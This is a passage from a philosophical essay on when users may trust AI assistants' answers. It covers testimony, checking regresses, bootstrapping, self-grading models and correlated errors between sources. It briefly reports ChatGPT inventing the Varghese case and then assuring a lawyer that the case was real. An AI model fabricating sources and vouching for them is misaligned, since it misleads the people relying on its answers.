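Fricker's two conditions help show what changes when the speaker is a machine. With people, listeners can often rely on sincerity, because most utterances that seem sincere are sincere, and she thinks liars often give themselves away by their manner. An AI answer has no manner that a user could learn to read in this way, and on most views there is no belief behind it that the words could express or misrepresent. *New sources of inaccuracy* similarly points out that many remedies for misinformation assume a communicator with intentions. The closest equivalent is to ask whether the company behind the AI is sincere, since it does have interests and might know when its product misleads.

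Whether to believe an answer then depends entirely on the assistant's competence, and the presumptions people make about each other are a bad guide to that. A stranger is most reliable about his own name, birthday and workplace. If he is obscure, those are among the facts an assistant is most likely to invent, yet it may do well on the plot of *Hamlet*, which the stranger may never have read. Someone who trusts an assistant as they would a stranger will therefore trust it on some subjects where it is unreliable.

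Responsibility is harder to assess. Sparrow and Flenady hold that an AI's output gives no reason for belief until a person vouches for it, and that this person remains answerable if it turns out false. The outcome in *Mata* roughly fits this view, since the court penalised the lawyers and their firm for what ChatGPT had made up. Their reliance on ChatGPT might have excused them a little, but it could not have justified the filing.

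Accountability is some evidence of accuracy, because someone who will suffer for being wrong has a motive to take care. It also gives the injured party somewhere to turn. But an assistant's record can also be evidence. If it has been right on 990 of 1,000 similar questions, that record supports its next answer even if nobody would apologise for a mistake. Sparrow and Flenady come close to conceding this. They allow that a person need not explain how a machine works to vouch for it, and that it may be enough for someone with a record of sound judgement to have observed its reliability over time.

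A user can also challenge a human speaker by asking how she knows. She may remember where she read it, or admit that she was guessing. An assistant will answer the same question, but Schwartz's exchange about *Varghese* shows how unreliable its answer can be.

### How much depends on the classification?

If AI answers are instrument readings, a user may not believe them by default. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a paper on robots by the philosopher Billy Wheeler that explains why. On some non-reductionist views, people may believe each other without evidence because testimony creates bonds between them, and nobody has such a bond with a gauge. The user would therefore need evidence that the AI is reliable. If it does well on one subject and badly on another, that evidence would have to concern the kind of question she is asking.

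If AI answers are testimony, a reductionist asks for much the same evidence. A non-reductionist trusts by default, but a reason for doubt can cancel that trust, and for many subjects the error rates are such a reason. Fricker's rule applies here: if a significant share of things of some kind lack a property, one shouldn't infer that a particular one has it merely because it is of that kind. Burge's argument applies least well to AI answers, because it treats intelligible language as a sign of a rational source that can be presumed truthful, and a language model produces equally intelligible sentences whether or not they have any basis.

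The positions largely agree in practice. On all of them, a user may believe an assistant about the boiling point of water, but an informed user may not simply believe it about a recently changed deadline for postal ballots. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) tests AI answers against reductionism, non-reductionism and a hybrid of the two, and finds automatic trust unjustified on all three. DuVall also argues that an assistant can count as a credible expert under the right conditions.

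These views still disagree about a user who has never heard that assistants make things up. A non-reductionist who accepts that an AI can testify may find her belief reasonable, though unlucky if it is false. On the instrument view, she had no basis for it. The views also disagree about second-hand evidence. Hardly any users have tested an assistant themselves, so they rely on published tests, which are testimony. Sosa's conditions permit that, but a strict reductionist wants reasons that don't ultimately rest on testimony.

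One might hope that users could manage without a track record by sifting answers as they read. Iizuka offers a simple model. Let *a* be the share of the AI's statements that are true, and *b* the chance that the user judges a statement correctly, accepting it if true and ignoring it if false. The chance that a statement she accepts is true is then

ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If an AI is right only 60% of the time and a user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers she accepts will be true. The improvement comes from her sifting, since the figure falls to 60% if her judgement is no better than a coin toss. People can sometimes recognise a right answer they couldn't have produced, such as the name of a half-remembered actor. But someone asking how many days Arizona allows for correcting a signature probably has no way to recognise the right answer. Iizuka himself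 says that only experiments can show how well people sift AI answers.

### Were search engines and encyclopedias any different?

A sceptic could point out that people have relied on encyclopedias for centuries and on search engines for decades without settling whether either counts as testimony. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, asks whether chatbots might offer the kind of truth people expect from reference works, something like "true according to lots of people who know". She argues that an assistant's answer does show what many people say about a topic, and that this is useful, subject to how coherent and diverse those people are.

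The comparison does show that a source need not be a single sincere speaker to deserve belief. But an encyclopedia entry has human authors or editors whom readers can ask to correct it, and every reader sees the same text, so one reader's complaint can help the next. An assistant composes a new answer each time, and often nobody has read it before the user does. A traditional search engine returns a list of pages, each with a publisher whom the user can judge. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, stress that a chatbot replaces this list with a conversation. In March 2023 one of them asked Google and ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted. Google's featured snippet gave 1503, and ChatGPT gave 1802. One question to an old model proves little about accuracy today, and people may also read a snippet without opening the page.

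The kind of information that training preserves may matter more. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) says that a language model inherits what people have testified to but lacks the standing of a testifier. It predicts that training will preserve the broad patterns of what people write better than it preserves who said something, where it came from or what later counted against it. A careful reader of an encyclopedia or a list of search results would use those details to decide whom to believe. The outdated answers about Minnesota's ballot witnesses fit this prediction.

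Reference works also earned their standing over many years, as readers and rivals found their mistakes. A new assistant doesn't have that record just because it answers the same questions. If it links to the page it used, a user can open the page and judge the human author as she would without an assistant. If she reads only the answer, she is relying on the assistant's record with that kind of question, even if she doesn't know what it is.

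## If every check must itself be trusted, where does checking stop?

Suppose a voter in Minnesota asks an AI assistant, "Who may witness my absentee ballot?" and it replies that only registered voters and notaries may. She doubts this and asks a different assistant, which agrees. Her belief now depends on the second assistant, so she looks for a published test of how well it answers such questions. The test is reliable only if its answer key is correct, and the testers copied the key from an official web page. Whoever wrote that page may have missed a change in the law. She could read the statute, but then she would be trusting the website that reproduces it, her own understanding of legal English and her memory of what she read.

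She may believe the answer if the check is reliable, and she may believe the check is reliable if a further check supports it. That further check needs support in the same way, so she never reaches one that needs none. This is the regress of checking, and philosophers were arguing about a general version of it long before AI assistants existed.

### Three ways a chain of checks can go

The oldest full statement of this problem comes from Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014). His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* lists five patterns of argument that lead people to suspend judgement, which another ancient author credits to a sceptic named Agrippa. Two of them raise a doubt by pointing out that people disagree and that things look different to different observers. The other three,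 which philosophers call Agrippa's trilemma, rule out the ways of answering that doubt.

The chain of checks may never end, because each proof needs another, which leaves the argument without a starting point. It may instead run in a circle, as when the voter trusts an assistant because it did well on a test and trusts the test because its answer key matches what the assistant told her. Otherwise she must stop somewhere, for example by accepting without further argument that the official page is right.

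Most people would choose to stop, and Sextus has three objections to that. First, if someone deserves belief when he merely assumes a thing, so does an opponent who assumes the opposite. Second, if the assumption is true, assuming it when he could have proved it makes it look suspicious, and if it is false, everything he builds on it is unsound. Third, if assuming is a good way to establish things, he might as well assume the disputed claim itself. The third objection is the awkward one for the voter, because if she is going to take the official page on trust, she could just as well take the assistant's first answer on trust.

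She will probably say that official pages are right more often than assistants are. That is a good reply, but it depends on her knowing how often each is right.

### Which comes first, the right answers or the test for them?

We find out whether a source is reliable by comparing its claims with the truth, but we need a reliable source to find out the truth. Sextus raised this difficulty too, known as the problem of the criterion. Its modern form owes most to Roderick Chisholm, who posed it as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? We seem to need an answer to each question before we can answer the other.

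The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* sets out the three responses Chisholm saw to this problem. A particularist starts with particular things she believes she knows and uses them to work out which methods are good. A methodist starts with a method and accepts whatever it produces. A sceptic holds that the questions of what we know and which methods are good each need the other answered first, so neither can be answered. People who test AI assistants mostly work as particularists, since they score the assistants against an answer key they already believe. A user who accepts any answer that links to a government website is a methodist.

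Chisholm thought that all three responses assume what they need to prove. He included the sceptic's, because the sceptic has no argument that the two questions depend on each other in this way. He preferred particularism because adopting a broad method at the outset seemed arbitrary to him, and particularism at least lets people make progress. But he also wrote that the problem "has no solution", and his critic Robert Amico complained that Chisholm had given methodists and sceptics no independent reason to change their minds.

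Later philosophers have proposed adjusting both sides together. Suppose five assistants all contradict a tester's answer key on one question. She looks again, discovers that the law has changed, and corrects the key, which alters every assistant's score. If the key had been right, she would have learned that all five assistants share a weakness. Careful testers do something similar, so an answer key can be a starting point and still be open to correction. This requires the tester to have another source to check the key against.

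### Hume's shrinking confidence

In Sextus's argument, checking undermines belief because the chain of checks has no starting point. David Hume argued instead, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that each check removes some confidence, so a long enough chain removes all of it.

Hume begins with arithmetic and logic, where the rules are certain but the people applying them make mistakes. So a person should be slightly less than fully confident even in a proof, depending on how often she has gone wrong before. But she could also be wrong about how often she goes wrong, so she must reduce her confidence again. Her estimate of how well she makes such estimates calls for a further reduction, and so on for ever. Hume concludes that the original belief must eventually shrink to nothing, however small each reduction is.

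Hume gives no figures, but if a reviewer starts with a confidence of 1 and each review leaves 95% of the previous confidence, the confidence after *n* reviews is 0.95ⁿ. It is 0.51 after 13 reviews and 0.49 after 14, at which point the reviewer thinks the claim more likely false than true. After 45 reviews it is below 0.10.

Hume's argument contains two mistakes. One is his claim that nothing finite can survive "a decrease repeated *in infinitum*". It can if the decreases shrink fast enough. Suppose the first review removes 5% of the confidence, the next 2.5%, the next 1.25%, halving each time. Confidence that starts at 1 then never falls below about 0.90, however many reviews follow.

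The more serious mistake is to suppose that every doubt about a check must count against the thing checked. A judgement about one's own reliability can be wrong in either direction, since people sometimes underrate themselves. Multiplying by 0.95 at each stage amounts to assuming that if the review is mistaken, the claim is certainly false. The full calculation has another term:

probability the answer is right = (chance the review is right × chance the answer is right in that case) + (chance the review is wrong × chance the answer is right in that case)

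Suppose a user treats an assistant as 95% reliable on some kind of question, then begins to doubt that figure. She decides that its reliability is equally likely to be 90% or 100%. The probability that its next answer is right is the average of the two, which is still 95%. She might then doubt whether the two are equally likely. Perhaps the odds are 60 to 40 in favour of 90%, or 60 to 40 in favour of 100%. Those odds give probabilities of 94% and 96%, and if she has no reason to favour either, the average is again 95%. She can keep adding doubts of this kind without losing any confidence in the next answer.

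Doubt should lower her confidence when she has a reason to think the answer is less likely to be right. If she learns that there is a one in ten chance that her question concerns a recently changed rule, and that the assistant gets only half of such questions right, she should drop from 0.95 to 0.905. But she should make that correction only once, because a further correction would require another fact about the question or the assistant, and Hume's later reviews supply none.

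Hume himself observes that checking usually makes people more confident. A mathematician trusts a proof more each time she goes over it, and more still when her friends approve it. Merchants set out their accounts in a way that gives them more assurance than any one accountant's skill could. These checks could have found an error, unlike merely reflecting that people are fallible. The user with the doubtful assistant can run a similar check by asking it ten questions whose answers she knows. If it gets all ten right, the chance that she has the perfect source rises from 50% to 74%, and the probability that its next answer is right rises from 0.95 to about 0.97. A single wrong answer would show that its reliability is 0.90.

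Hume didn't expect anyone to accept his sceptical conclusion, and said that nobody ever had "sincerely and constantly". Nature, he wrote, makes us judge as it makes us breathe. He argued that after a second round of self-doubt the reasoning becomes strained and the ideas faint, so later doubts hardly affect what we believe. He took this as evidence that belief comes from custom and feeling more than from reasoning. His account may be good psychology, but it explains only why people ignore the argument, while the calculation above shows why they are right to ignore it.

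### Why a source can't vouch for itself

The easiest way to end the chain of checks is to ask the source itself whether it can be trusted. Reid compared this to asking a man whether he is honest, when an honest man and a liar would both say yes. Schwartz did much the same when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case.

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, so he calls to mind how the page of the timetable looked. The remembered page is also a memory, and unless he can test it, it can't confirm his memory of the departure time. Wittgenstein writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". He compares the man to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true.

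A second copy of the newspaper will show that a smudge has made a 3 look like an 8 in the first, but it won't reveal a reporter's mistake, because every copy contains it.

The same limit appears in a puzzle from Barnett (2013), *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. A knight or a knave would always say yes, and a fool would say yes half the time. If Raymond initially thought the three types were equally likely, he should now raise the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to 40%. The answer is some evidence that the stranger isn't a fool, but it doesn't help Raymond tell a knight from a knave, so asking a source about itself can expose random error but not consistent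 error.

Barnett largely disagrees with the many philosophers who think there is something specially wrong with using a source to establish its own reliability. He thinks Raymond goes wrong before circularity comes up, because he believes a stranger he has no reason to think reliable. Raymond would have been just as wrong to believe the same stranger about the way to the harbour. This explanation suits people who demand reasons before trusting anyone, but those who allow trust by default have to find another fault in what Raymond did.

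### The fuel gauge

Most of this debate concerns an example that Jonathan Vogel described in 2000 and that Titelbaum goes through step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*. The fuel gauge in Roxanne's car works well, but she has no evidence about whether it does. On the first day she sees that it reads "F" and comes to believe that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right this time. The next day it reads a quarter, so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and again infers that the gauge was right. After many days of this, she has an unbroken record of correct readings and concludes from it that the gauge is reliable.

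She has never looked in the tank. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping, and nearly all of them think it can't give her a good reason to trust the gauge. Explaining why is harder, because each step seems reasonable if we grant that she is entitled to believe what a reliable gauge reads.

Titelbaum's explanation is that her investigation could not have gone against the gauge, because she knew before starting that she would record a match whatever the needle did. He calls this a no-lose investigation and holds that an investigation that can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either. A perfect record was as probable with a broken gauge as with a good one, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

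He adds a story about a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer. The king orders Giacomo to spend the evening describing his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is true and with convincing inventions if it is not. Giacomo really is a seducer, and every tale he tells is true. At the end of the evening, the king has no more reason to believe the rumour than he had at the start, because he ordered the favourable evidence himself.

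Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends well beyond gauges. Suppose he sees a table that looks red in a furniture shop, and his son worries that it may be a white table under red lights. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, discusses Cohen's imagined reply that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore isn't a white table under red lights. This should not satisfy the son, since a white table under red lights would look the same. In *Bootstrapping*, Cohen extends the point to someone who tests his own colour vision by using it, which would make its reliability "implausibly easy" to establish. He concludes that the problem arises for any theory that lets a source give us knowledge before we know the source is reliable.

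Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, shows how hard it is to check a source of belief without relying on it. To prove that eyesight is reliable, one might collect beliefs based on sight and count how many were true. But if someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the obvious way to check is to go and look. A camera would help, but somebody still has to look at the photograph, or at the output of a machine that reads it. The argument isn't logically circular, because its premises don't include the claim that the senses are reliable, but nobody could gather those premises without relying on the senses. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. He calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on that source, and he thinks the senses, memory and reasoning are probably all basic.

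An AI assistant is not basic in this sense, because people can open a court record, read a statute or measure a wall without asking it anything. Alston could find no way to avoid circularity when checking eyesight, but someone who checks an assistant's answer by asking it again chooses that circularity, usually because asking again is quicker.

### A model that marks its own work

A developer without an answer key might try to measure a model's accuracy by asking it 100 questions, then showing it each answer and asking whether the answer is correct. If the model approves 97 and the developer reports an accuracy of 97%, the developer is in the same position as Roxanne, who checks her fuel gauge against a tank level she knows only from the gauge. The developer has used the model's output both as the answers being tested and as the standard for testing them.

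Suppose 80 of the 100 answers were right, and the model approved all of those and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. It would do this if it had learned the same mistake it was supposed to catch. For example, if an outdated rule appeared on thousands of web pages, the model would give it as an answer and then approve it when checking. The likelihood ratio of its approval is 100% to 85%, or about 1.18, so an approved answer has an 82% chance of being right, only slightly above the 80% before the check.

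Unlike the gauge, the model can catch some of its own errors. Roxanne could never have recorded a mismatch, but the model rejected three answers and was right about all three. A model may pick an unlucky word while writing an answer and still recognise the result as wrong when it reads it back, so marking its own work is not strictly a no-lose investigation. Researchers can measure how much it catches only with answers that come from somewhere else. Without such an answer key, the developer can't see the 17 false approvals or tell whether a high approval rate reflects a good model or lenient marking.

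It would not help to ask the model how good it is at marking. That only adds another reading from the same gauge.

### Where might justification end?

Philosophers have tried accepting each branch of Agrippa's trilemma, and some have tried to step outside it.

Foundationalists think some beliefs need no support from others, so the chain can stop with them. Reid counted among these first principles the belief that our faculties are reliable, which he thought common sense tells us directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* raises the question of how we know common sense is reliable. If the answer is common sense itself, Reid's view seems no better than believing a guru is trustworthy because he says he is. Foundational beliefs also tend to establish little on their own. The voter may know without argument that she sees certain words on a screen, but she still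 needs a reason to believe they state Minnesota law correctly.

Wittgenstein suggested in his last notebooks that checking stops at things that stay exempt from doubt so that we can investigate others, as a door's hinges must stay put if the door is to turn. He didn't count these things as knowledge. Crispin Wright developed this into the view that we have a right to take certain things for granted without evidence, because refusing to would halt all inquiry. Duncan Pritchard replied that this seems to show only that trusting our faculties is practical, which sceptics never denied, and gives no reason to think that those faculties are reliable.

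Coherentists replace the chain of checks with a web of beliefs that support one another. A person has good reason to hold these beliefs when the whole web fits together well enough. But fiction can fit together too. The invented *Varghese* excerpt and ChatGPT's assurance that the case was real supported each other and had no connection with any court. A coherentist can answer that the web has to include everything else a person believes, such as Schwartz's knowledge that his own search had failed to find the case. The web then fits together much less well, though this is because of the search.

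Infinitists accept the endless chain. They say that a belief is reasonable if another reason is always available, and that nobody has to recite them all. This matches how good inquiry feels, since a careful person can usually say more when challenged. But if each reason is good only if the next one is, the justification seems to be put off forever. One can also construct an endless series of reasons for a falsehood.

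Externalists stop the regress by denying that a person has to complete the chain of checks. According to reliabilism, the best-known version of externalism, whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to have it. Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* defines a belief as justified if and only if a highly reliable process produced it and the believer has no reason to distrust it. On this view, a child can know that there is a dog in the garden without having heard of optics, and a user can gain knowledge from a reliable instrument without being able to prove that it is reliable.

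The standard objection to externalism is the case of Roxanne. If a reliable gauge lets her know how much fuel is in the tank, it is hard to say why she can't also learn that the gauge is reliable just by reading it. Alston accepted that such circular arguments can justify a belief, provided the source really is reliable, but he admitted that this was "to offer a stone instead of bread". A crystal-ball gazer can equally say that if the practice is reliable, its record will show that it is. People ask about reliability to tell good sources from bad ones. If two users have identical evidence, but one has a good assistant and the other a bad one, externalism doesn't help them find out who has the good one.

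Robert Nozick and others proposed that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. This condition would block the bootstrapper. Roxanne fails it because she would have trusted a broken gauge just as much. The condition is similar to requiring a likelihood ratio above 1, though philosophers have found that it wrongly rules out some ordinary inductive knowledge. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues more generally that the tools of probability can solve some of reliabilism's most pressing problems.

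The clause about defeaters matters to people who use AI because someone with good reason to doubt a source can't remove the doubt by consulting the same source. Anyone who has read about invented citations has good reason to doubt an assistant's closed-book answers on case law, and needs something other than the assistant to remove that doubt.

None of these theories has won general agreement, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the problem is a genuine paradox with no fully satisfactory solution. The disagreement matters less in practice, because almost everyone in the debate would agree that Roxanne should check the gauge with a dipstick. Titelbaum complains that they seldom explain what makes a dipstick "independent". The dipstick is independent under the definition of independent errors given earlier, because for any given amount of fuel, a fault in the gauge doesn't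 make a wrong dipstick reading more likely.

### What an unproved check can still do

The regress does show that no check produces certainty from nothing. Every check has a trusted base, the parts that people rely on without checking. When the clerk of the court searched for *Varghese* and found no such case, the trusted base included the court's filing system and the clerk's care in searching it. Some methods make the base very small, such as using a short computer program to verify every line of a mathematical proof, but none removes it.

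Sextus's argument has force against someone who wants a proof that would silence any opponent. Most people who check an answer want to be wrong less often, and a check can help a good deal with that even if no one has proved that it works. It also doesn't follow from the argument that one unproved assumption is as good as another.

A user can learn something from a check she only half trusts, without first settling the regress of checks. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, and a check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a pass raises that chance to 97.7%. But suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the check is useless and passes 95% of all answers. On average, she then expects it to pass 57.5% of wrong answers, and a pass still raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to 93.7%.

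If she were sure the check was useless in this way, a pass would leave her confidence at exactly 90%, because the check is as likely to pass a wrong answer as a right one.

That also answers Sextus's question about why the voter shouldn't simply assume the first answer is correct. If the second assistant learned from the same outdated pages as the first, it will tend to approve the old rule about ballot witnesses whether or not the rule still holds. The voter can also go wrong when she checks the current text of the statute, if she misreads it or the website has an error. But those mistakes are unrelated to the ones behind the assistant's answer, so they are unlikely to lead her to the same false rule.

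## How far can agreement between sources raise confidence?

The Minnesota voter's second assistant gave the same answer as the first. That agreement could have been strong evidence that the answer was correct, or almost none, depending on how often the two assistants make the same mistakes. Probability theory can quantify the difference.

### Bayes' rule with two sources

Write H for a claim, E for some evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is

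P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The same rule gives the probability that H is false, again divided by P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form:

odds on H after the evidence = odds on H before × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

The bracket is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a probability of 80%.

Now let the evidence be that two sources, X and Y, both assert H. The probability that both do so is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X has. So

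odds after both = odds before × [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The second bracket measures how much evidence Y adds. If the two sources' errors are independent, X's assertion doesn't change the probability of Y's, given whether the claim is true, so Y counts for as much as it would alone. If Y repeats whatever X asserts, true or false, both probabilities in the bracket are 1 and Y adds nothing.

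Agreement between independent sources can justify more confidence than either source has alone. Suppose a claim starts at 10%, and two experts with separate evidence each arrive at 50%. Each expert's evidence moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 9. Someone who hears both should multiply the starting odds by 9 twice, which gives 9:1, or 90%, whereas averaging the two opinions would give 50%.

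*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson, 2021) uses marbles to show that how far two experts' agreement should raise confidence depends on how much evidence they share. An urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles, and someone secretly marks one. The first expert sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others picked at random. She can't see the mark, but seven of the ten marbles are white, so she puts the chance that the marked one is white at 70%. A second expert then looks in the jar and also reports 70%. If the nine unmarked marbles have been replaced with a new random selection, a listener who hears both reports should go up to 84%, because 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84. If they are the same nine, the second expert has only counted them again, and the listener should stay at 70%. If about half of them are new, the listener should settle roughly halfway between. The two reports are the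 same in every case, so the listener needs to know how many marbles were replaced to interpret them.

### Two sources that are each right 80% of the time

Suppose a user asks two assistants the same question, and each assistant gets 80% of such questions right. The question has several possible answers, and when both assistants are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

If the two sources' errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, which is 2.4% of all questions. They therefore agree on 66.4% of questions, and when they agree, the user's confidence should rise from 80% to 64 ÷ 66.4, or about 96%.

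Now suppose the error correlation is 0.39. For two sources with the same error rate q and error correlation φ,

P(both wrong) = q² + φ × q × (1 − q)

If φ is 0, both sources are wrong at a rate of q², as expected by chance. If φ is 1, the rate is q, because whenever one source is wrong the other is too. Here q is 0.2 and φ is 0.39, so both assistants are wrong on 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16 = 0.1024 of questions. Each assistant is wrong alone on 0.2 − 0.1024 = 0.0976, and both are right on the remaining 1 − 0.1024 − 2 × 0.0976 = 0.7024.

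| Outcome | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.6400 | 0.7024 |
| Only the first right | 0.1600 | 0.0976 |
| Only the second right | 0.1600 | 0.0976 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.0240 | 0.0614 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.0160 | 0.0410 |

The assistants now agree on 0.7024 + 0.0614 = 0.7638 of questions, and an answer they agree on is right 0.7024 ÷ 0.7638 = 92% of the time. Working in odds gives the same result. If the first answer is right, the second assistant agrees with it 0.7024 ÷ 0.8 = 88% of the time. If the first is wrong, it agrees 0.0614 ÷ 0.2 = 31% of the time. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, compared with 6.7 for independent errors, and raises the odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to about 11.4:1.

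Disagreement changes confidence much more than agreement does because it is rarer. The assistants disagree on 23.62% of questions. On 9.76% of all questions, they disagree and the first is right, so when they disagree, confidence in the first assistant's answer should fall from 80% to 41%. The second assistant's answer also has a 41% chance of being right, and there is a 17% chance that both are wrong.

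These figures are realistic for AI. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language models on one task. It also cites a larger study in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

How much agreement raises confidence also depends on the kind of question. If two sources are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they must give the same wrong answer, so agreement raises confidence only to 94% with independent errors, and to 87% with a correlation of 0.39. If the question asks for a date and each wrong source picks one at random, two wrong sources will hardly ever match, so agreement is close to proof. But if the sources have all missed a change in the law, they will give the same outdated deadline.

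### Condorcet's jury theorem

A user might hope to approach certainty by asking enough sources. The best-known argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who wrote about majority voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of his theorem. It assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that all voters have the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

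For three voters, that probability is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), since either all three are right or exactly two are. If p is 80%, three voters reach 90%, five reach 94% and nine reach 98%. If p is only 60%, 101 voters still reach about 98%. As the group grows, the share of voters who are right settles close to p, as the share of heads does over many coin tosses. The majority of a large group is therefore almost sure to be right if p is above a half, and almost sure to be wrong if p is below it.

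The theorem is correct, but its assumptions almost never all hold at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, complain that its conclusion that crowds are nearly infallible has misled some people into believing it and others into rejecting the whole approach.

### Why separate sources fail together

Jurors who vote in secret can't influence each other's votes, but their votes can still be correlated if they all heard the same lying witness. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) traces such correlations to common causes, meaning anything that affects more than one person's opinion.

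The truth is usually a common cause of the sources' answers, so the definition of independent errors holds it fixed. Other common causes can still make sources agree. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunny weather makes jurors lenient. Even if we know a defendant is innocent, one vote to acquit suggests that the sun was out, which makes another vote to acquit more likely. They also describe a team of doctors whose pregnancy test has given a rare false negative. Doctors who rely on the result will tend to make the same mistake, even if they never speak to each other.

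One way to recover independence is to compare only cases that share the same truth and the same common causes, such as the evidence and the weather. Among those cases, one juror's vote carries no further information about another's. But this undermines Condorcet's assumption that each voter is more often right than wrong. For example, a doctor may be right about most of her patients but not about most of those whose test misled her.

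Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore prove a different theorem. Each voter is right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, where the circumstances are misleading, and the votes on any given problem are independent. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy. Suppose 90% are easy and p is 80%. One voter is right 74% of the time, a majority of three 82% and a majority of nine 88%. No group gets above 90%, because extra voters make the majority more likely to be right on easy problems but more likely to be wrong on hard ones.

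There is still a case for asking more than one source if easy problems outnumber hard ones. *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* describes large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups".

The ceiling applies even when problems don't divide so neatly. Suppose that on a fraction c of questions, every source gives the same wrong answer, however many the user consults. The majority can then be right on at most 1 − c of all questions. Someone who knows only that most or all of the sources agree should therefore be at most 1 − c confident in their answer. If c is 5%, even a thousand sources can't justify more than 95% confidence. Questions on which sources fail together but give different wrong answers don't count towards c.

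Even a tiny c can matter when people need very high confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give an example from cryptography, where programs often check whether a number is prime. A standard test wrongly passes a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should cut the chance of a wrong pass to at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could alter the program so that it passes every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of such an error at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the chance calculated from the test alone, and extra rounds don't reduce it.

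### How many independent sources is a group worth?

Statisticians can convert a group of correlated sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. Score each source 1 if it is wrong on a question and 0 if it is right, and take the average score across k sources. The more independent sources there are, the less this average varies from question to question. If v is the variance of one source's score, the variance of the average is v ÷ k for independent errors. If every pair of sources has error correlation φ, it is (v ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ). The number of independent sources that would give the same variance is

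effective number of sources = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli takes this formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. When the correlation φ is 0.39, two sources count as 1.4 independent ones, five count as 2.0 and nine count as 2.2. As the number of sources k grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ φ, so any number of sources with this correlation counts as at most about 2.6 independent ones.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that, for numerical estimates, a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

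The formula is more useful for deciding whether to consult a tenth source than for deciding how far to trust nine that agree, because it reflects the average correlation over many questions. The same average can come from a slight tendency to err together on every question or from a few questions on which all the sources fail, and unanimity justifies very different levels of confidence in the two cases.

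### When unanimity is a bad sign

Gunn and colleagues show that extra agreement can lower confidence. They consider an identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick out a criminal from a line of people, and start with a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13.3% of the time. They add a 1% chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether he is guilty or not.

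Their assumptions give these probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

| Witnesses, all agreeing | No chance of bias | 1% chance of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 59% |

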